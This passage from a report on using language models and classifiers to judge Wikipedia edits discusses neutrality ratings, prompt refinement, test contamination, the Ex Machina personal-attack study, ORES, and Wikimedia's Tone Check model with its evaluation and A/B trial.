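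DeepSeek-V4-Pro called 86.9% of the articles neutral, while Claude Opus 4.6 called 25% neutral. Grok-4 and Mistral-Medium-3.5 were in between, closer to DeepSeek. No editors rated the articles, so the models' accuracy is unknown, but DeepSeek and Claude cannot both be close to the editors' standard.

Vlahos and colleagues also repeated the ratings for 200 articles without the definition in the prompt. On a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favor", 86.25% of the ratings did not change. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, since about two thirds of all ratings in the main experiment were "neutral". Still, the definition seems to have mattered much less than the choice of model.

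The models agreed more when comparing the encyclopedias as a whole. All four, including Grok-4, rated Grokipedia as more biased on average than Wikipedia. A developer who only wants to know which of two collections is more neutral may therefore get the same answer from models that disagree widely about single articles.

### Better instructions for a more precise task

Instructions helped much more in a task with narrower definitions. In *WIKISTAR*, Ehrlich, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds scientifically important changes in the histories of Wikipedia articles. A language model compares each edited section with its previous version and assigns either one or more of ten labels, such as "New Scientific Information" or "Academic References Added", or the label "Non-Scientific Edit". Four annotators with scientific training labelled 1,387 edits by hand.

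The first prompt defined each label in one sentence. The refined prompt added rules on what to include and exclude, an example for each label, warnings about common mistakes, and an instruction to decide first whether the edit was scientific at all. The table shows the macro-averaged F1 over all labels.

| Model | One-sentence definitions | Refined instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
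| GPT-5-mini | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The annotators' labels scored 0.91 when compared with one another in the same way. Adding more worked examples to the prompt lowered the F1 to 0.78.

Instructions may have worked better here partly because the annotators and the model applied the same written definitions. On the 104 edits that all four annotators labelled, their average Cohen's kappa was 0.89, whereas neutrality labels come from thousands of editors who apply a broad policy in their own way. The label that depends most on interpretation, "Change in Scientific Narrative", was also the hardest, with an F1 of 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.72 for the annotators. Judging neutrality is more like applying this label than checking whether an editor added a reference.

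The text in this test comes from real editing histories, but the researchers' annotators supplied the labels, so the test does not measure agreement with the editors who made the changes. Because the researchers oversampled scientific edits, non-scientific edits make up 31% of the benchmark, although they make up most of a typical article's history.

GPT-5.4's published scores imply that it recognised about 92% of the scientific edits and wrongly called 13% of the others scientific. On the benchmark, 94% of the edits it called scientific were scientific. At the same error rates, this precision would fall to 44% if only 10% of edits were scientific. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers chose the benchmark's edits partly by LLaMA's labels, so the non-scientific ones probably include many that are easy to mistake for science.

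### Prompts compared with trained classifiers

In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) compared prompting with training on a larger scale. They replaced the classifier in each of 24 published language-processing papers with Jev, a commercial model that answers multiple-choice questions with a probability for each option. Jev received the original label definitions but no training examples. It matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets, counting a score up to 0.5 points lower as a match.

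Jev matched all 8 methods that had not trained on the paper's labelled data, but only 4 of the 38 that had. The overall result of 12 out of 46 is not a general success rate, because Šuppa and Kopčan chose the 24 papers by hand, 15 of them as likely hard cases.

One of the test sets covers the reasons for edits, though in scientific papers rather than on Wikipedia. It has 2,312 edits with five labels: grammar, clarity, fact or evidence, claim, and other. For example, adding the word "camera" after the name of a camera model counts as a clarity edit. The researchers compared Jev with methods that learned from some or all of the labelled data.

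| Method | Labelled data used | Macro-averaged F1 (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, prompt only | None | 66.7 |
| Jev, optimised questions | 500 training labels plus a validation set | 73.9 |
| Fine-tuned encoder, a small language model | Same | 75.1 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, a larger language model | Same | 81.7 |
| Original paper's method | Full training set | 84.3 |

A prompted language model in the original 2024 paper scored 37.0, so prompting has improved greatly. But 500 labels from the target data still raised the best score by 15 points. Jev's "optimised questions" are also a form of training, because a search program rewrote the questions many times, kept the versions that worked best, and fitted a small statistical model to the answers.

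Jev fell short on 34 test sets, and Šuppa and Kopčan attributed the gap on 18 of them mainly to labeling conventions that are not evident from the label names. In one hate-speech set, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, while the annotators applied it to 150.

The researchers tested this explanation by adding such conventions to the original questions as extra sentences. This raised the score by an average of 2.5 points, compared with 14.4 for the full optimised questions, so conventions that are easy to write down explain only part of the gap.

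Lan and colleagues found that researchers often omit definitions or examples for their edit types, and that some types, such as "Style and Readability" in one scheme, have neither. Wikipedia's neutrality policy is much better documented, but editors also follow habits that it does not spell out, which may be one reason quoting it did not help.

### Tests that a model may have seen

Johnson and colleagues note that language models learn partly from Wikipedia. A test drawn from Wikipedia's past revisions may therefore be contaminated, meaning the model has already seen some of the test material. Contamination usually raises scores, so a high score is harder to interpret than a low one.

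A model that was trained on the articles may recognise the wording that survived and so guess which version an editor replaced. If its training data also included the published dataset, it may have learned the labels too. The neutrality edits that Ashkinaze and colleagues used date from 2004 to 2019, and the corpus has been public since 2020, so the models could have been trained on both. The researchers note that accuracy was poor despite this possible leak.

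Ehrlich and colleagues' labels were new, so the models they tested cannot have memorised them. Training on the articles would also help less in that task, because the prompt already includes both versions of the section. But the labels for edits to scientific papers were public by 2024. Šuppa and Kopčan did not test whether any model had been trained on them, and the models' training data are not public. If Jev had been trained on these labels, its score of 66.7 would overstate how well a prompted model classifies new edits.

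Editing histories can help avoid this problem because every revision has a date. A developer can limit the test to edits made after the model's training data ended. Comparing scores on old and new edits can also help detect contamination, but newer edits may be harder. An older model whose training data ended before both sets of edits can serve as a control. Suppose the newer model scores 10 points lower on the new edits than on the old ones, and the older model scores 3 points lower. Contamination could then explain up to about 7 points of the newer model's drop.

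### Prompts that fit one sample too closely

A developer who tries many prompts on the same labelled sentences and keeps the best will usually overestimate its accuracy, because the best score is partly due to luck. If 18 prompts all had a true accuracy of 0.58, and their measured scores had independent errors with a standard error of 0.029, the best would score about 0.63 on average. The best of Ashkinaze and colleagues' 18 combinations also scored 0.63. Their combinations were tested on the same sentences, so chance alone would produce a smaller spread, and GPT-4 did better on average than ChatGPT 3.5. But 0.63 probably still overestimates the best combination's accuracy a little.

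Researchers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one sample and testing it on another. Ashkinaze and colleagues developed their optimised prompts on 70% of 300 edits and tested them on the rest. Ehrlich and colleagues do not describe a separate sample for refining their prompt, so some of the rise from 0.69 to 0.82 may be specific to the benchmark. Refinement raised LLaMA's score by only 0.02, so a prompt that works well for one model may do little for another.

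Šuppa and Kopčan developed their search for better questions on eight task configurations, including the test data. They then fixed its settings and ran it on five more test sets. In each group, it closed a median of 72% of the gap between Jev's plain prompt and the original method, which suggests that the procedure was not overfitted to the first eight. Results on the five new sets ranged from 33% to 106%, so the median does not reliably predict the result on any single task.

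A carefully tested prompt can still reproduce the wrong standard if the developer refined it until the model agreed with crowdworkers. The crowd's judgments then enter the classifier through the prompt instead of the training data. As with Hube and Fetahu's test on the Abortion article, a held-out sample from the same crowd would not reveal this problem, so the developer still needs some labels from editors.

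## Classifiers run on whole or live editing histories

Three classifiers have run on Wikipedia itself, not just on test sets. One, trained on crowdworkers' judgments, scored 63 million past comments for personal attacks. ORES, trained on volunteers' judgments, scores edits as people save them. Tone Check, trained on warnings that editors had placed on articles, prompts newer editors about promotional wording while they write.

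### Personal attacks in 63 million comments

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2017) studies how often people attack one another on the English Wikipedia's discussion pages, and who does it. The pages held 63 million comments from 2004 to 2015, too many for crowdworkers to read, so the researchers paid them to label about 116,000, trained a classifier on those labels and ran it on the whole collection.

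They first drew 37,611 comments at random, but a majority of workers judged only 0.9% to be attacks, too few for training. So they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of each block. Attacks made up 16.9% of this second sample and 11.7% of the two combined. At least ten workers judged each comment. Agreement among them, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.45, compared with 0.124 for the workers who judged biased wording for Hube and Fetahu.

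The best classifier was a small neural network that used short sequences of characters as input, which probably helped it recognize misspelled insults. Its training targets were the fractions of workers who saw an attack, so 7 votes out of 10 gave a target of 0.7 instead of 1. Area under the ROC curve was 0.966 with these targets and 0.959 with majority votes.

For context, the researchers compared the classifier with crowdworkers. They randomly split the judgments on each comment into two groups, treated one group's pooled judgment as the truth, and measured how well the other group predicted it. The classifier did as well as the pooled judgments of three workers. This is a sensible way to test a replacement for crowdworkers, but it measures only agreement with them.

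The 0.966 was also measured on the labelled mixture, in which two thirds of the comments came from blocked users, and the figure for the full collection could be higher or lower. Neutral comments written during a quarrel are probably harder to tell from attacks than ordinary neutral comments are, but attacks that led to a block may be unusually blatant.

### A threshold that gets the total right

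To count attacks, the researchers had to convert the classifier's scores into yes-or-no labels. They chose a threshold that balanced precision and recall, because when the two are equal, the classifier flags as many comments as there are attacks.

Suppose that 90 of 10,000 comments are attacks and a classifier flags 90 comments, 54 of them correctly. Its precision and recall are both 0.60. The 36 false alarms cancel out the 36 missed attacks, so the estimated attack rate of 0.9% is correct even though 40% of the flags are wrong.

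The share of comments a classifier flags matches the true share only if its false positives and false negatives cancel on a random sample. If a developer balanced them on the labelled mixture instead, with precision and recall both at 0.70, the false-positive rate would be about 4%. The classifier would flag about 4.6% of random comments, five times the true share.

Missed attacks and false positives that cancel out overall may not cancel out within a group of users. In the first example, recall is 0.60 and the false-positive rate is 0.36%. If these rates hold everywhere, a group with attacks in 5% of its comments would appear to have 3.3%, and a group with 0.1% would appear to have 0.4%. The first group's true rate is 50 times the second's, but its estimated rate would be only about eight times as high.

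Wulczyn and colleagues checked for such errors by comparing the classifier's results on subgroups with crowdworkers' results, and found them similar. The check is less sensitive for small groups because the random sample contained only about 340 attacks. A group with a tenth of them would have about 34, so its true rate would be uncertain by about a third in either direction.

This affects one of their main conclusions, that most attacks do not come from a few malicious users or from unregistered ones. If unregistered users attack more often than others, a flattened estimate would understate their share of attacks. The estimate of the overall attack rate, 0.8% to 1.0%, does not depend on the classifier because it comes from the random sample alone.

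Like the Abortion test, the subgroup check relied on crowdworkers and could not show whether Wikipedia's administrators would agree with them. Workers could mark that a comment only reported or quoted an attack, but the researchers did not use that answer, so an editor who quoted an insult to complain about it may have been counted as an attacker. The classifier also read each comment without the discussion around it.

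### ORES and the two kinds of damage label

People edit the English Wikipedia about 142,000 times a day, and their changes go live without review. Patrollers, the volunteers who check new edits, have long used software to find the bad ones. Halfaker and Geiger (2020) write in *ORES* that the tools editors built during Wikipedia's rapid growth between 2005 and 2007 were designed for speed, and that newcomers met automated predictions and standard warnings instead of people. They cite research that links this to a steady decline in the number of editors.

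ORES, the Objective Revision Evaluation Service, was an attempt to improve on programs such as Huggle, STiki and ClueBot. At its launch, its developers complained that these programs encouraged patrollers to reject newcomers' changes as if they were all made in bad faith (The Register, 2015). The first version could judge edits on the English, Portuguese, Turkish and Persian Wikipedias, according to MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence aims to make Wikipedia friendlier and better* (2015). By 2020 it had 110 classifiers for 44 languages.

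Its developers trained the models on people's assessments of edits and articles. For edits, they treated whether the change was damaging and whether its author acted in good faith as separate questions. A newcomer who breaks a formatting rule, for example, has made a damaging edit in good faith. A tool that predicts both damage and good faith can suggest that the patroller send a message along with the revert.

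Labeling edits by whether they were reverted takes much less work. If editors on the English Wikipedia reverted edits at the French rate of 5.3%, these reverts would provide about 7,500 positive examples a day. But a revert shows only that someone undid a change, which could have been vandalism, an honest mistake, or an edit rejected in a dispute. Reverts also leave out damage that nobody noticed.

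Reverts also depend on which edits patrollers read. Suppose newcomers and experienced editors each make 1,000 edits, 50 of them damaging. Also suppose a tool leads patrollers to read 90% of the newcomers' edits but only 30% of the others. If patrollers revert all the damage they see, they will revert 45 edits by newcomers and 15 by experienced editors. A classifier trained on those reverts would rate newcomers' edits as three times as likely to be damaging. If that classifier then selected the edits patrollers read, the next set of labels would be at least as skewed. A test on held-out reverts would contain the same error. Volunteers who judged a random sample of each group's edits would find about 5% damaging in both.

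Volunteers' judgments take far more work to collect, and they still reflect the standards of the people willing to judge. Halfaker and Geiger let volunteers choose the training data, request a classifier for their own purpose, audit its predictions and dispute them in public. They did not try to settle on one correct standard, and different classifiers may contradict one another.

Better labels did not by themselves change how patrollers treat newcomers. Five years after the launch, Halfaker and Geiger wrote that Wikipedia's often hostile quality control remained largely unchanged. They cite the view that how an interface presents predictions and how people organise their work around them matter as much as how the model functions. Even a good model flags many good edits at this scale, since a false-positive rate of 1% would mean about 1,400 a day on the English Wikipedia.

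### Tone Check and the case for it

Tone Check uses a BERT model to detect promotional wording, which Wikipedia's editors call "peacock" language, in new text before its author publishes it. If the model detects any, the editing software asks the author to consider revising the tone. The prompt is meant for newcomers and "junior contributors", who have made few edits. The Wikimedia Foundation plans and documents the project on public task pages such as *Tone Check*.

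The case for the feature rested on an October 2024 count that the Wikimedia Foundation attributes to the English Wikipedia. Of the edits in which newer volunteers added content, 56% contained at least one word from a list of peacock words. Editors reverted 22% of those, compared with about 15% of the rest.

The list is a poor predictor of reverts. On these figures, editors reverted about 19% of all edits, and a listed word appeared in 65% of the reverted edits and 54% of the others. A rule that flagged every edit with a listed word would have a balanced accuracy of 0.56. Some listed words are surely harmless in context, and editors probably let some slanted sentences stand, so neither the list nor the reverts can be treated as the correct labels. The 7-point gap in revert rate between edits with and without a listed word also need not be an effect of tone, since people who write promotional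 text may break other rules.

### Languages without labels

The Foundation's engineers needed examples of single sentences or paragraphs with peacock language, and they tried two sources in the editing history. They extracted the changed paragraphs from reverts whose comments mention the English guideline by its shortcut, WP:PEACOCK. They also tried an inline template that editors attach to a particular sentence.

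Reverts and templates both depend on local habits. In Wikimedia Foundation's *Verify cost of gathering peacock training/evaluation data for top 20 languages*, an engineer searched for equivalents of the English ones in the other 19 languages. Japanese had 301 matching reverts and Spanish 259, but French had 26 and Indonesian 15. The Portuguese template appeared in 11,608 revisions, although the same sentence could recur in many of them.

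| Data found in 2025 | Languages |
|---|---|
| Enough for evaluation | Spanish, Japanese, Arabic, Portuguese |
| A guideline or template, but few examples | French, Romanian, Polish, Persian, Chinese, Indonesian |
| No guideline or template | German, Russian, Italian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Hebrew, Turkish, Norwegian, Czech |

Editors who replied explained some of the gaps. A Romanian editor said people there use the shortcuts for peacock words and for vague "weasel words" more or less interchangeably. A Czech editor knew of no common term for peacock words, which fall under the neutrality policy. The engineers later widened the search to comments that mention neutrality in general. They found more examples, but the change altered what the label meant.

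The model was trained on coarser labels, page-level templates such as the banner for peacock language. As in Wong and colleagues' work, the training pairs came from revisions in which editors added or removed a template. German has no equivalent templates, so the researchers used the English ones for the German data too, and much of the "German" training text was in English.

Researchers had also trained the model on the content of whole revisions, but the live check sends it only a passage of new text and the page title. Wikimedia Foundation's *ToneCheck.js* leaves the field for the earlier text empty. The model does not receive the article's sources, so it can judge tone but not due weight. In an example from Wikimedia Foundation's *FY2024-25 Q4 Goal*, it gave "this is a great example of work" a probability of 0.882. The phrase would trigger a prompt, because the default threshold listed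 in Wikimedia Foundation's *mw.editcheck.ToneCheck* is 0.8.

### What volunteers were asked to judge

Staff first labelled about 300 edits themselves, as described in Wikimedia Foundation's *Evaluate efficacy of Tone Check model output (internal review)*. They found nothing they thought warranted changing the model, according to the Foundation's *Adjust Tone Check model (v1) based on internal review*.

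The Foundation then asked experienced editors to judge the model's output, with at least three reviewers per language and preferably five. Wikimedia Foundation's *Invite volunteers to review Peacock language model (v1)* required the edits to be less than a year old. Reviewers viewed each change in a tool and answered yes or no. The team received enough reviews in English, Spanish, French, Portuguese and Japanese, which became the first languages that Tone Check supported.

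For comparison, the engineers included good edits that experienced users had made to the same articles, limited to changes in one place. Using the same articles avoids the flaw of Featured Article negatives. But experienced editors probably write differently from newcomers in many ways besides tone, and only newer editors would see the prompt. A model could therefore look better in this review than it would on newcomers' edits alone.

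A second review in autumn 2025 covered 15 more languages and went badly. When a search of comments found too few edits in a language, the engineers added unfiltered ones. The search found only 29 samples in Latvian. Wikimedia Foundation's *Q1 FY2025-26 Goal* records that some Hebrew samples only added references and many Arabic samples only added category tags. Neither kind of edit contains a sentence whose tone anyone could judge. Volunteers reported that the Dutch, Latvian, German and Polish samples were full of vandalism, reverts of vandalism and tiny irrelevant edits.

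The flagged samples in this set had an average probability below 0.8 in 14 of the 15 languages, and as low as 0.58 in Latvian. Many of the flags that volunteers were meant to judge would therefore not have reached editors at the default threshold.

The engineers first hoped to replace the bad samples with the model's own training data. Wikimedia Foundation's *Define process for validating Tone Check model eval data* describes why this did not work. The reviewing tool displays only the difference between two revisions, but a training label applies to a whole page, so the difference may contain no promotional text. In one Latvian article about a bank, the only change was the addition of the neutrality template itself.

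They then moved the reviews to spreadsheets of plain text. For Dutch and German they used training or validation data, translating the English passages in the German set. For Polish and Latvian they combined results from comment searches with unfiltered edits and preferred those the model scored highly. Each solution weakens the test. A model usually does better on text from its own training, and translated English differs from what German newcomers write. Picking edits by the model's confidence leaves out borderline cases and gives reviewers little evidence of what the model misses.

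The samples were also small, with a target of 150 per language, ideally half flagged and half not. If reviewers agreed with 60 of 75 flags, precision would be 80%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 87%.

### The randomised trial

The Foundation began an A/B test of Tone Check on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias on 3 September 2025. The test randomly assigned people to a test group, which saw the prompt when the model detected a problem, or a control group, which did not. The model also ran on the control group's edits, so edits that received the prompt could be compared with edits that would have received it.

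Wikimedia Foundation's *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check* set out the test's measures in advance. The main ones were the share of new-content edits published without biased language, the share of new-content edits that were not reverted, and the share of started edits that were successfully published. The team also planned to watch for signs of harm: more reverts within 48 hours, more abandoned edits, more blocked users, and many people dismissing the prompt as irrelevant. It also decided in advance how it would respond to each outcome.

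| Possible outcome | Planned response |
|---|---|
| Completion of edits falls by 20% or more | Pause expansion, then limit the number of prompts or change the design |
| Reverts or blocks increase | Pause expansion and look for patterns of abuse |
| More edits have neutral wording and survive | Expand to more wikis |
| Wording becomes more neutral but reverts increase | Pause expansion, and examine the reverted edits and the tool that detects bias |
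| No change in wording and no harm | Pause expansion and look for the reason |

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Report on Tone Check leading indicators* gives early results for 8 to 22 September. The Tone Check prompt appeared in 421 editing sessions and in 125 (9%) of the 1,377 new-content edits published by the test group. People completed 66.7% of the edits in which it appeared, compared with 68.3% of eligible edits in the control group. A 20% fall from the control group's rate would have brought completion to about 55%.

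Authors dismissed at least one prompt in 57% of the published edits with prompts. The share was 64% on desktop and 39% on mobile. This is not a false-positive rate, because authors can dismiss a correct prompt or accept a wrong one. The team also collected the reasons people gave.

Edits in the test group were reverted 5.3% less often on desktop and 19% less often on mobile than eligible control edits. These are relative changes based on few cases. If the true revert rate fell from 20% to 17%, a trial would need about 2,600 edits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The test group had 125 edits in these two weeks.

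Edits whose authors revised the text after seeing the prompt had almost half the revert rate of eligible control edits. This comparison is misleading because people who take advice are probably more careful in other ways, while the control group includes both careful and careless authors. A fair comparison includes everyone who saw the prompt, whether or not they revised their text.

The team considered lowering the model's threshold so that the prompt would appear more often, but decided against it because changing it at the three wikis during the trial would have made the results harder to interpret.

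### Effects that a score cannot measure

A test score measures how often a model agrees with a set of labels, but Tone Check is useful only if it leads people to write better edits. A model with 90% precision would achieve nothing if everyone dismissed its prompts, and a less precise one could help if authors reread their text and improved it. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference between the groups to the prompt. The 2024 count did not allow this, because edits with and without peacock words came from different people. A trial also uses the text that newcomers write, in its natural proportions, so nobody has to guess how common promotional wording is.

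Reverts are more useful as a trial outcome than as training labels. They are noisy in both groups of a trial, but as long as patrollers treat the groups alike, the noise favours neither group and only makes a real effect harder to detect.

Measuring neutral wording is harder. The Wikimedia Foundation team recognised in *Investigate approaches for evaluating presence/absence of non-neteural tone* that it needed a scalable way to detect non-neutral tone in published edits before it could attribute a specific change in behaviour to a prompt. Using the Tone Check model for this would be circular, because an author who reworded a sentence until the model no longer flagged it would count as a success even if editors still found the sentence promotional. Reverts are a partial check because people decide them. The trial also does not measure how much promotional text the model misses, since neither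 group receives a prompt for it.

### Release and expansion

According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Offer Tone Check as default-on feature at partner wikis*, a general release at the three trial wikis depended on the trial's outcome. The Foundation reports that in March 2026 it planned to announce the findings and turn the feature on there for all newcomers and junior contributors. It has since marked that release as completed, while the task of releasing Tone Check on all wikis remains open. Under the decision rules, only an increase in neutral edits that survive would have justified expansion.

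The same model also searches existing articles for passages that newcomers could improve, in a feature called Revise Tone. In a trial on the Arabic, English, French and Portuguese Wikipedias, newcomers completed 38.7% more of these tasks than of the default copyediting tasks, with no drop in edit quality, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Revise Tone Structured Task*. The trial ended on 9 July 2026, and the feature is now available to everyone on those wikis. Completion may have risen because revising a highlighted passage is easier than open-ended copyediting, so the result is not evidence that the model picked the right passages.

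Tone Check's model now supports 17 languages, but not Hebrew, Dutch or Norwegian, which were among the 15 in the second review. Wikimedia Foundation's *AI/ML Request* proposes about 1,000 labelled samples for each further language. With 500 flagged samples, a measured precision of 80% would be uncertain by about 3.5 points. According to the request, each evaluation tests whether the model can apply a wiki's own rules on biased language as well as read its text. Wikis with detailed policies and organised records of biased passages will therefore have priority, and the communities that leave the fewest usable labels will come last.
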